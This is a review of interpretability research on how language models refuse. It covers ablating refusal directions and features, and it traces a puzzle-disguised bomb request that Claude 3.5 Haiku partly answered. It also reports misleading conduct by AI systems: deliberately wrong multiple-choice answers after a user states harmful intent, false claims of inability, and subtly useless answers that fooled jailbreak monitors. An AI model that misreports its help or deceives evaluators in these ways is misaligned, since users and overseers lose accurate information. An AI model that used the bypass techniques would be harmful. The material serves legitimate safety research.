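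The results broadly supported the sequence. Patching had an effect only at the word that differed in roughly the first six layers, and only at the last token after layer 12. In the layers between, the model moved information from that word to the last token, and the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction kept growing.

Tan's results were less clear for individual components. Patching any one attention or MLP block hardly changed the refusal score. Eight attention heads in the middle layers looked promising because the last token attended strongly to the harmful word through them. Patching in their values from harmless requests removed about 90% of the difference in the score, and the model then answered the harmful requests. But in the reverse test, patching the eight heads made the model refuse only one of the three harmless requests. On a larger and more varied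 set of prompts, patching them did not lower the refusal rate. Tan suspects that the heads matter only when the harmful word comes at the end of the request.

Tan called the work "a largely negative result" and doubted that a crisp refusal circuit exists. Three pairs of prompts and one small model are too little evidence to rule one out. But the work does show why a circuit should be tested on varied prompts. The eight heads explained 90% of the effect on the matched pairs, and a researcher who had stopped there would have reported a neat circuit without learning that it failed on other prompts.

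When Tan set the refusal direction to zero at layer 5, later layers rebuilt it almost to its original strength. The rebuilding was weaker when Tan ablated the direction at a later layer, which left fewer layers to restore it. Because of this self-repair, ablating a component can understate its contribution in a normal run.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same thing among features. They also used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Starting from features close to the refusal direction, they searched for sets they could ablate to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. These sets worked on 33% of 861 harmful prompts for Gemma and 70% for Llama. Ablating equal numbers of random active features worked on five prompts for Gemma and none for Llama.

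In these sets, 1,656 of the 2,538 features for Gemma and 77 of the 110 for Llama were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of successes fell from about 284 to 103 for Gemma and from about 603 to 372 for Llama, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing. They concluded that ablating the active features had switched on some of the inactive ones, which helped to restore the refusal.

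They checked this by recording which features became active after the ablation. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features did, but about 97% of those became active on the special token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the request, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activations cannot depend on what the user asked. Yeo and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, excluded this token from their own study because its unusually large activations were uninformative. The Llama features may therefore reflect a general disturbance more than a backup for refusal.

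The evidence for Gemma is stronger. Its redundant features were active across a range of tokens, and only 16% of their activity was on the first token. When the researchers amplified these features on harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as dangerous and, at higher amplification, refused to discuss it. Llama did not clearly refuse in the same test.

A backup of this kind is inactive in a normal run, so the attribution graph of a refusal would leave it out. The graph might show a complete route from the request to "I can't" and still poorly predict what would happen if a jailbreak blocked that route.

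### How many components can share one direction

A single direction can control a behaviour that many components produce partly because they all add to the same residual stream. If x is the vector in that stream and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the amount of refusal signal in x is

```
r · x = r · (starting vector) + r · (output 1) + r · (output 2) + …
```

Each component may add only a little, but later layers respond to the total. At layer 10, Tan measured a total of about 4 on harmless requests and about 11 on harmful ones, and the model began to refuse clearly at around 6. Suppose ten components contribute equally to the difference of 7. Patching one would lower the total from 11 to 10.3, and the model would still refuse. A researcher would have to patch eight to bring the total below 6. Ablating the direction removes the whole total, however many components contributed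 to it.

This would explain the puzzle in Llama-2-7b-chat. Six heads, especially with their output doubled, could add enough to a harmless request to cause a refusal. Damping the heads on a harmful request left the other contributions in place, while subtracting the vector lowered the total directly.

Many components also seem to read the direction. Tan found that it barely lines up with the output vector of any token, so it does little to raise the score of a word such as "I" directly. Later layers must therefore translate it into words, and Tan found that many of them contributed. Self-repair does not undo a full ablation, because Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, including wherever later components wrote it again.

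Overlap among features explains why different directions can have the same effect. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that recur across all eleven kinds of refusal, and many more that are specific to one style or subject. They reconstructed the eleven directions from refusal-related features alone, with cosine similarities typically between 0.85 and 0.97. Two directions can therefore be very different mixtures of features and still act on the same core. The sum is also consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because a vector that does not lie along r at one layer can still change how much of r later components write.

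None of this explains why training would make so many components write in the same direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that part of the reason is that refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words. Suppose that the correct first token of a refusal is "I". During training, the push on the model's final vector is proportional to

```
w(I) − (average of w over all tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities)
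```

where w(I) is the output vector for "I", the pattern that the final vector must match to give that token a high score. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", the first term is the same for every harmful request, whether it is about weapons or fraud. All the examples then push in roughly the same direction. If refusals start in sixteen different ways, the pushes spread out. Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors occupies. For the target tokens alone, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first token, so it is 1 when all refusals start alike and 16 when sixteen openings are equally common.

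Labunets tested this on OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters and released checkpoints from each stage of training. Ablating a refusal direction had almost no effect before chat training, when the model seldom refused anyway, but it reduced refusals after the first round of fine-tuning. Labunets then trained versions of the chat model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared them when each had just reached a 60% refusal rate. With more openings, the refusals spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

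Because the questions stayed the same, the result supports a causal role for the openings, at least in one small model. But the account is incomplete, since the main direction of the training updates had an average cosine similarity of only 0.56 with the refusal direction at the layer Labunets used for ablation. Pretraining may explain some of the difference, as Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that models without chat training already refuse some requests.

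### Different training, different routes

While Labunets varied the wording of the refusals, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) varied the training method in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They took the pretrained versions of three models and trained each in three ways. The first was imitation of example responses, and the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe to the examples. The third was ORPO, a preference method in which the model learns from pairs of good and bad responses.

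The methods led to different behaviour. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
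| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

In all three models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction from training with reasoning grew gradually through the layers, while the one from plain imitation peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

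Nguyen and colleagues also patched individual attention heads and MLPs, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In the Llama model trained by plain imitation, the component with the largest effect was a head in layer 30 that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP in layer 31, which strongly promoted refusal. After preference training, the effect was spread over several MLPs. The original model also mattered, since MLPs dominated in Qwen under all three methods.

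The two kinds of imitation are easier to compare with each other than with preference training, which used a different and smaller set of prompts (11,179 rather than 20,000). The preference training results therefore mix the effects of method and data. Comparing the two kinds of imitation is still complicated, because when a model is trained to reason in writing before it refuses or complies, its refusal may not be determined by the end of the prompt. This could explain why its refusal direction grows more slowly and has no sharp peak.

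Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models trained by plain imitation are vulnerable to role play and similar jailbreaks because their refusals depend on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. The data for Llama and Gemma fit this explanation, but the team did not test it by changing the role of the heads and retesting the jailbreaks. The nine trained models also differ in many respects, so other explanations would fit as well.

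The details of each route are also less certain than the broad differences. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, the ranking of the most important components stayed much the same when the researchers resampled the prompts, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlations were only 0.45 after plain imitation and 0.39 after preference training, partly because many components had similar effects and could swap ranks. Results also varied between runs on the same prompts. In two runs of the same preference-trained Gemma model, with the same settings and hardware, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

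## Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a plain request and answering a disguised one

Studies of refusal directions mostly average over many prompts, so they show what refusals have in common but not how a model gets from the words of one request to "I can't". Lindsey and colleagues traced that path in Claude 3.5 Haiku in two case studies. One examines a refusal that depends on a chemical fact, and the other compares a dangerous request that the model refused with a disguised version that it partly answered. They selected both cases because the tracing worked, so neither shows how often the model behaves this way.

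### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

The first request was for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will write an advertisement for either product alone, but it declines to advertise the combination, which releases chloramine, a toxic gas. No single word in the request is harmful, so the refusal must depend on something the model learned about the two products together.

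Lindsey and colleagues built the graph backwards from the word "I", because this model's refusals usually open with "I apologize". Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia feed a group of features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. That group feeds features for harmful requests. Those feed features for an assistant refusing, which promote "I". Features that respond to the chat format of alternating human and assistant turns also contribute. The boundaries between the later groups are fuzzy, so another researcher might have drawn them elsewhere.

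The graph also contains features that represent an assistant warning a user. The chat-format and refusal features normally suppress these through negative edges. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training favoured the stock apology so strongly that it displaced a warning, which would have been a reasonable reply.

To test the graph, three groups of features were suppressed in turn by setting each to −2 or −3 times its normal value. The model then wrote its most likely reply.

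| Suppressed group | Effect on other features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the products | Refusal and warning features weakened | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Refusal weakened, but the danger features remained | Something closer to a public safety notice |
| Chat format | Refusal weakened, and the warning features were released | An immediate warning |

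The late warning in the first row appeared because the suppression did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own reply. Once the model had written those words, it could still link them to the danger.

All three interventions stopped the usual refusal, but only the first produced the advertisement. A study that counted stock refusal phrases would have scored the three replies the same. The differences between the replies are also evidence that the interventions did not just damage the model generally, because each reply fits what the graph shows about the group that was suppressed.

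These replies are better evidence than the changes in other features. When the software suppresses a cross-layer feature, it fixes the values in the layers the intervention covers, so effects on features in those layers match the graph automatically. Only later features and the output can show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later, which is a concern for a chain with this many steps.

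The result in the second row is also relevant to what a refusal direction represents. In open models, ablating that direction usually led to harmful text. In Claude, suppressing the harmful-request features removed the refusal, but the reply was still safe. The model wrote the advertisement only when the researchers suppressed its knowledge of the danger. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the directions in earlier studies may represent harm in general more than the act of refusing. They say another possibility is that Claude had stronger safety training, so researchers have to intervene at an earlier step to make it comply.

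### From particular harms to harmful requests

A graph of one prompt does not show whether the same harmful-request features take part in other refusals. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues used connection weights that do not depend on the prompt. The weight V between a feature *i* and a later feature *j* is the part of the usual connection weight that runs directly along the residual stream.

Taken alone, these weights are misleading. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights even though they never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and they correct for it with activations recorded on a large sample of text:

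```
T(i→j) = V(i→j) × mean(a(i) × a(j)) / mean(a(j))
```

Here a(i) and a(j) are the activations of the two features. The fraction is the average activation of *i*, weighted toward places where *j* is strongly active. Suppose two pairs of features each have a weight of 0.5. In the first pair, *i* has an activation of 4 whenever *j* fires, so T is 2. In the second pair, the features never fire together, so T is 0.

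The correction can hide real connections. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and T is again 0, so the measure handles suppression badly. The measure also leaves out influence through attention.

Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and followed these corrected weights backwards to features for assassination, criminals and blackmail, which are not specific to chats. They also followed the weights forwards to refusal features in later layers. As a check, they built attribution graphs for 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of varied harmful requests, and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another.

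The vectors that these features write fall loosely into several groups by meaning. This suggests that the model uses something more complicated than a single yes-or-no test for harm, and it agrees with evidence from open models that several directions can control refusal. The harmful-request features also tend to fire on the line breaks between the user's message and the reply. Similarly, much of the information about harm in Llama-2-7b-chat was on a formatting token after the request.

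Lindsey and colleagues distinguish features for particular harms from features for harmful requests. A feature for software backdoors, for example, activates mostly on the kind of text used for pretraining. Harmful-request features activate on many subjects, usually in chats where the user has asked for something inappropriate, and they receive input from the features for particular harms. The researchers found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text. They propose that a model learns many separate harm concepts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines them into a general harmful-request feature that triggers refusal.

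*Finding features causally upstream of refusal* independently supports the first part of this account. It used a different method on a small Gemma model and also traced refusal back to particular harms.

The evidence about fine-tuning is weaker. A transcoder learns features from the text it is trained on, so one trained without chats could lack refusal features whether or not fine-tuning had created them. A better test would compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) made this comparison in open models and found that fine-tuning often strengthened existing circuits rather than teaching a new capability. In one model, though, the refusal directions transferred less well between the pretrained and chat versions, so fine-tuning may have changed that model more. Fine-tuning may therefore build the general feature in some models and mainly strengthen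 it in others.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the arrangement to a funnel, in which many harm detectors feed a few general features and those feed a few stock refusals. They ask whether researchers could classify jailbreaks by the level of the funnel each one blocks. The jailbreak in their second case study acts near the top.

### The same request, plain and disguised

When a user asked plainly how to make a bomb, Claude refused. In the graph, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These last features, together with features for the chat format, activate the general harmful-request and refusal features, which promote "I" as the first word of the reply.

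The disguised version hid the key word in a small puzzle. Claude solved the puzzle, wrote the word, gave one sentence of partial instructions, and then refused to go into detail. The reply still counts as harmful compliance because Claude gave part of the help requested.

The model's first output was the hidden word, but the graph suggests that it had not yet identified the topic when it wrote that word. Features for separate letters each raised the score of the finished word, and no step in the graph combines them into the concept of a bomb. The model therefore had no representation of the topic that could have activated the harm features. Its spelling mistakes are consistent with this explanation, since in about 10% of attempts it got most of the word right but the end wrong. A transcoder can miss concepts, though, so the absence of a combining step is weaker evidence than a visible step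 would be.

Once the model had written the word, the word became part of its input. Features for bombs, explosives and requests for instructions then became active, but the reply still continued towards an answer. The graphs for the next few words mainly show copying, grammar and features for giving recipes or other instructions, with no strong path towards refusal.

### Why the harm features stayed weak

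These graphs show only active features, so they explain the words the model wrote but not why it failed to refuse. A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph and trace its inputs, but first has to pick it out from tens of millions of others. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking, for example, for inactive features that would fire if a single active feature were removed. In this case, the candidates came from the features that were active on the plain request.

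Lindsey and colleagues found two features at the decoded word's position that plausibly relate to harm or refusal. One reached about 30% of the maximum activation it had on the plain request, and the other about 10%. Two similar features earlier in the prompt reached only about 2% of their activation on the plain request. A less specific feature that often accompanies refusals reached 30%.

A feature can stay weak because other features suppress it, as familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, or because an input it needs is missing. Tracing the feature's inputs would reveal suppression as negative edges, but a missing input leaves no edge to find. The comparison with the plain request suggested a missing input. On the plain request, features for making a bomb had connected the topic to the harmful-request features. In the disguised case, these features were inactive on the decoded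 word and became active only after the model had written "To make a bomb". Lindsey and colleagues therefore proposed that the model had represented a bomb and a request for instructions without combining them.

They tested this by setting one of the bomb-making features at the decoded word to 10 times the level it reached later in the reply. The harmful-request features rose to about 70% of their level on the plain request. The most likely next word changed from "To" (87% probability) to "I" (85%), and the model refused immediately.

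The researchers also tried activating early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. They tested a range of strengths, but the probability of a refusal rose from almost nothing to at most 6%, and refusal never became the most likely outcome. In the example they show, activating a general feature at 50 times its normal level brought the harmful-request features to only about 22% of their level on the plain request.

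The general features are a stricter control than a random direction, because they concern the same topic and the researchers pushed at least one of them harder. The result supports the idea that the missing step was connecting the topic to the request. But the researchers set the specific feature to 10 times its later level, far above its natural strength, so the result does not show that restoring it to its natural strength would have been enough.

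The rest of the reply suggests that the bomb-making features, at their natural strength, would not always be enough to make the model refuse. After the model had written "To make a bomb", both features reached roughly 80% of their level on the plain request, but the probability that it would break off with "I" was still only about 5%. By then it had begun a sentence of instructions, and features that favoured continuing the sentence competed with those that favoured refusing.

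### A refusal at the end of a sentence

The model could still have withheld the instructions at this point. One word later, about 30% of its continuations avoided giving specifics. The outcome was also sensitive to wording, since a small change to the puzzle made a refusal likely at the same place. Once the model started giving details, almost every likely next word continued them until the sentence or clause ended.

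At the end of the sentence, the most likely next word was "However" (59% probability), which introduced the refusal. In the graph, harmful-request features combine with features for the start of a new sentence to promote this word. Another group of refusal features makes "However" less likely and promotes "I", which would begin a more direct refusal. The new-sentence features therefore seem to mainly influence how the model phrases its refusal.

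Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero in two experiments. In the first, they froze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The probability that the next word would be "I" rose from 12% to 81%, and the model refused directly, as one would expect from the graph. In the second, they let the attention patterns change in response to the intervention. The most likely next word became "then", at 98%, and the model continued the instructions.

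The same change to the same features led to a refusal when attention was frozen and to harmful compliance when it was not. The attribution graph represents the first run, because its edges depend on frozen attention. The second run is closer to how the model normally works, and there the refusal depended on the new-sentence features. These features must have influenced which earlier words the model attended to. They may, for instance, have helped it retrieve information about the harmful request, but Lindsey and colleagues did not trace this step.

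The result also shows a weakness in checking graphs with attention held fixed, a common method that Ameisen and colleagues used in their own intervention experiments. Such a test would have confirmed the graph here, and a researcher might have concluded that the model would refuse without the new-sentence features.

Attention also mattered in the test that activated a feature for making a bomb. The model refused only when its attention patterns were free to change. Attention may explain the original failure too. The bomb and the request for instructions were at different positions in the text, and if attention never combined information from the two, the features for making a bomb would have lacked the input they needed. The graph would omit both the failed connection and the features it would have activated.

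Attention is difficult to add to a graph because each attention score depends on two token positions, the one attending and the one attended to. Explaining a score therefore involves pairs of features, one from each position. An average token has about 235 active features, so a single attention head could involve about 55,000 pairs for just two tokens. Several heads may also share one task, so the pairs for any one head could be misleading. A later study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread does trace attention, in cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to users who state a harmful intent.

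### A disguise that made refusal more likely

In April 2025, Chen and Lindsey described another disguised version of the bomb request in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. This version presented the key word differently, and Claude refused it. They had planned to use it as a baseline for the successful jailbreak, expecting that the disguise would push the model towards complying, but not far enough.

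The model put the word together, activated features for bombs and weapons, and then activated harmful-request features that promoted "I". Chen and Lindsey found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed little. The topic features mostly fed the harmful-request features directly. In the first disguise, this direct effect had been too weak to cause a refusal.

If the graph was right, changing the request from making a bomb to detecting one should not affect the refusal. Chen and Lindsey tried this, and Claude still refused. Its reply implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. When they asked the same harmless question using the first disguise, Claude answered it fully.

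Chen and Lindsey then asked a question about detecting a bomb, using the second disguise for only the key word. Claude refused this too, although it answers the same question when the word is written normally, so the second disguise made refusal more likely than ordinary wording does. This effect was not apparent from the two refused requests about making a bomb because Claude's replies to them were so similar. Chen and Lindsey thought to test the harmless versions only after noticing which features were missing from the graph.

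The graph did not show why the second disguise had this effect. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the plain question about detection, which Claude answered. Most other paths back from the harmful-request features ended in error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the disguised word resembles jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature supporting this.

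They had more success explaining why the model misdescribed the harmless question. They traced the word "creating" in its reply to features for bombs and features for an assistant refusing. When they strongly suppressed the refusal features, the model instead named the actual subject, bomb detection. The model had already begun its reply with "I do not provide", so it had to finish the sentence with something it would plausibly refuse. The tendency to finish a sentence kept the model refusing here, just as it had kept the model giving instructions in the successful jailbreak.

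This follow-up also shows that a feature's published examples can make it look more specific than it is. Some features in the graph seemed specific to making bombs, judging by the example texts Anthropic published with it. Chen and Lindsey tried more varied prompts and found that one of these features also responded to usernames, computer code and an emoji. It responded more strongly to a username containing the letters "bomb" than to a question about how to make one. They had labelled the features using a different, internal set of examples, so the public ones had not misled them. But the explanation of the first disguise depends on distinguishing features for bombs from features for making bombs, and a reader with only the public examples could easily get that distinction wrong.

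## Claude 3.5 Haiku giving wrong answers when a user states harmful intent

Attention probably contributed to the failure to refuse the first disguised bomb request, but nobody traced how. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced attention in a simpler case in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 129 two-choice questions with and without an opening statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without the statement, but only 62 (48.1%) with it.

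The study appeared in *Circuits Updates*. Its authors ask readers to treat it as preliminary work, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting, rather than as a mature paper.

### A pair that differs by one statement

The two versions of each question have the same wording, options and correct answer, so they match much more closely than a plain request and a jailbreak do. The outcome is also easy to score because the answer is a single letter. It can't start as one kind of response and end as another, and it can be checked against an answer key instead of the usual lists of refusal phrases. Because the model answered every question correctly without the statement of harmful intent, its errors are unlikely to come from not knowing the answers.

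The statement of harmful intent also makes the prompt longer, and an odd opening might lower accuracy by itself. A harmless opening of similar length would be a useful further control.

### Splitting an attention score

An attention head chooses where to look by comparing vectors. The token that is gathering information supplies a query, and every token it could look at supplies a key. The head computes both from the residual stream with two learned matrices, and their dot product is the attention score:

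```
score = (W_Q · x_q) · (W_K · x_k)
```

Here x_q is the residual-stream vector at the attending token, and x_k is the vector at a token it can attend to. The higher a token's score is relative to the other tokens' scores, the more attention it receives.

Kamath and colleagues describe each of these vectors as a sum of features, plus an error for whatever the features miss. Multiplying out the formula then splits the score into one term for each pair of features:

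```
score = sum of a(i) × a(j) × w(i,j) + bias and error terms
```

Feature *i* is on the query side and feature *j* on the key side. Their activations are a(i) and a(j), and w(i,j) measures how strongly the head responds to the combination. Positive terms raise the attention score and negative terms lower it. This method is called QK (query-key) attribution. It explains the scores better than the final attention pattern, because a head may attend to one token mainly because another scored low. Researchers still have to find such effects by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the same comparison into readable parts in a different way.

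Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution on the question about the end of the Second World War. Earlier graphs had shown the answer "B" but not how the model picked 1945. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945. Some heads always tend to attend to that feature, and do so more when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one, which changed the model's answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had found heads that attend to the correct letter in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Goel and colleagues call them answer selection heads.

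### Where the right answer gets lost

Goel and colleagues used the "correct answer" feature to check whether the errors occur because the harmful statement changes which option the model represents as true. The feature was weaker overall after a harmful statement, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. It was more active on the incorrect option in only about nine cases, while the model got 67 questions wrong. In at least 58 cases, then, the model gave the wrong letter even though the feature was more active on the correct option.

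How much this shows about what the model "knows" depends on whether the feature's label is accurate. A feature that steers answer selection might represent the option the model will give rather than the true one. But if it represented only that, it should have moved to the wrong option when the answer did, and it mostly didn't.

The attention heads often attended more to the incorrect option than to the correct one, so the interference happens in or before the attention step. If the heads still fetched the correct answer and a later part of the model, such as the final MLP, flipped it, they would attend mostly to the correct option.

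The remaining explanation is that refusal features interfere with attention. When Goel and colleagues broke down the attention scores, they found that the need for an answer and the "correct answer" feature still combined to raise the scores, as usual. But harm-detecting features on the key side also combined with refusal features on the query side to lower them. As a result, the two options had similar scores, and the incorrect one often scored slightly higher.

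The researchers named one refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active where an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. They compared its interactions with those of 1,000 random pairs of features in a standard answer selection head. Its interaction with harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, while its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. The refusal feature therefore lowers attention to whatever looks harmful, rather than acting on correctness directly.

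The figure of 3.4 is weaker evidence than the interventions, because a score that low could occur by chance. If the scores of random pairs followed a bell curve, about one pair in 3,000 would be that low, and a single head can involve tens of thousands of pairs.

### Restoring the correct answers

Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because damage should push accuracy on two-choice questions towards 50%. The researchers got the same result when they changed the feature only where it entered the queries of some middle-layer attention heads. This is a more specific test, since it leaves the feature's other effects alone. Attention also shifted back towards the correct answers. (Holding attention fixed, as the earlier attribution graphs do, would have hidden the effect.)

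A small invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that an option's score depends on its "correct answer" feature, its harm feature and the strength of refuse-and-redirect:

```
score = 2 × correct − redirect × harm
```

Without the harmful statement, redirect is 0, and the "correct answer" feature is 2 on the right option and 0.5 on the wrong one. With the statement, redirect is 1. The "correct answer" feature falls to 1.5 on the right option and stays at 0.5 on the wrong one, while harm is 4 on the right option and 1 on the wrong one. The last column shows each option's share of attention, counting only these two options.

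| Run | Right option's score | Wrong option's score | Attention to the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Harmful statement | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| Redirect set to 0 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Harm on the wrong option raised to 4 | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| Harm on the right option set to 0 | 3 | 0 | 95% |

The model passes over the right option only because it looks more harmful than the wrong one. If both looked equally harmful, their attention scores would fall by the same amount, and the model would divide its attention between them as before.

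Goel and colleagues tried real versions of the interventions in the last three rows. Suppressing refuse-and-redirect gave the 93% result. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, which would be surprising if the model were not comparing how harmful the options look. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently help, although it works best in the invented example.

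The simple account is therefore incomplete. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm with many features across many layers, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. Consistent with this, the successful harm intervention needed changes at more layers, and at earlier ones, than the intervention on the refusal feature. The researchers also found that refuse-and-redirect interacts with error components in ways they have not fully worked out.

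### Is it strategic?

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines it as strategic, context-dependent suppression of a capability, and distinguishes it from ordinary failure and safety-motivated refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers depend on context, and the model can answer the same questions correctly, but it is harder to show that it is strategically hiding the correct answers.

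The model's 48.1% accuracy doesn't settle whether it recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a test that clinicians use to detect people who fake impairments. Someone who doesn't know the answers to forced-choice questions will score at about chance, so someone who scores well below chance is probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them. Guessing on 129 two-choice questions would usually give between about 41% and 59%, so 48.1% looks like guessing. A model that always avoided the right answer would score close to zero.

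However, if a model reliably answers two-choice questions wrong, a user can infer the right answers. Scoring at chance reveals nothing, so the 48.1% score could come from a careful strategy or from confusion.

An average can also hide a preference for certain letters. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, and none scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects. Llama 3 8B chose E or F for 58% of its answers, regardless of where the correct answer was. Asking Claude each question again with the options swapped would show how much of its behaviour depends on position.

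The internal evidence favours confusion over deliberate withholding as the explanation. Goel and colleagues asked whether the model reasons through several steps about how to withhold the answer, but the mechanism they found needs only a refusal feature that turns attention away from harmful content. Similar interactions seem to occur when the model holds back openly. One involves a feature for medical symptoms and appears when a user asks for a diagnosis and the model refers them to a doctor. Another appears when a user asks for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a legitimate one.

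In conversation, users can normally see when a model redirects them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, defines redirection as declining a request while offering related information. A model limited to a single letter cannot decline, so the same tendency may lead it to give the other letter. The wrong answer would then be a side effect of a habit learned for longer replies. This explanation fits the evidence better than a plan to deceive, though the experiments do not rule out a plan that the features fail to capture.

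Chat training probably matters too, since the base model scored 100% on the dataset and was unaffected by harmful statements. Goel and colleagues don't know whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

### Withholding without a refusal

Whatever its cause, a wrong answer of this kind fits neither of the usual labels, refusal and harmful compliance. Counting refusal phrases would classify it as compliance because it contains none, but the user didn't get the harmful help. It is covert withholding, in which a model gives less help than it could without saying so. This may protect someone from a user who means harm, but a user whose intentions the model has misread also gets a wrong answer, with no sign that it is wrong.

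Models can withhold help covertly in other ways. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against probes, simple classifiers that read internal activations. Some harmful answers became "soft refusals", which steer towards harmless content without declining, or "pseudo-compliance", which looks like help but contains no usable instructions. Others became disrupted text. In the versions selected from training with continuously updated probes, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals.

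Models can also withhold help by denying an ability. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat in text characters but said it had no such ability when asked about a bomb. About three-quarters of the pairs the researchers tried showed this split, and none showed the reverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku listed code repositories when asked to search for "delicious fish", but said it couldn't search when asked for "rotten fish". It had no internet access in either case, so the denial was accurate, and the only difference was its willingness to improvise. The researchers make no strong claim about how common this is or why it happens.

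Anthropic says it wants its models to be open about declining. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values the company intends for Claude and warn that its behaviour may not always match them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage saying that Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and should not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. Anthropic has not always followed this rule itself. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that limited the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user, then made them visible within days.

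Covert withholding is much harder to spot in long answers on dangerous subjects than in multiple-choice answers, because long answers often have no answer key. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or harmless in practice. The models did this even when other options were available, so a restrictive answer format can't fully explain it. These responses fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor the team tested, so a benchmark could count them as successful attacks. Probes on the models' internal activations detected them reliably.

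## Paired graphs in Llama 2 and whether graph shape predicts failure

Probes can flag a suspicious response without anyone having to interpret individual features. Some researchers have looked for a similar signal in the shape of attribution graphs, such as how many nodes two graphs share or how strong their main paths are. The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on people to label features and follow paths, which is too slow for thousands of prompts. If successful jailbreaks changed the shape of a graph recognisably, software could check for it.

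Wagle and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-2-7b-chat. Their experiments provide much less support than their abstract suggests. The abstract describes experiments on several models, a strong correlation between structural changes and unsafe behaviour, and interventions that make models more robust.

### How the graphs were built and compared

The study uses 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and a jailbreak attempt. Wagle and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, each with 4,096 features. The model's vectors also have 4,096 entries, so these transcoders have much less capacity than usual to separate concepts that share neurons.

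Memory limits restricted the main graphs to the first six of the model's 32 layers (0 to 5). Each edge connects features at the same token position in neighbouring layers, so the graphs omit the information that attention carries between tokens. This omission is serious when a jailbreak leads the model from a harmless topic to a harmful one, because the model has to move information between positions to connect the two.

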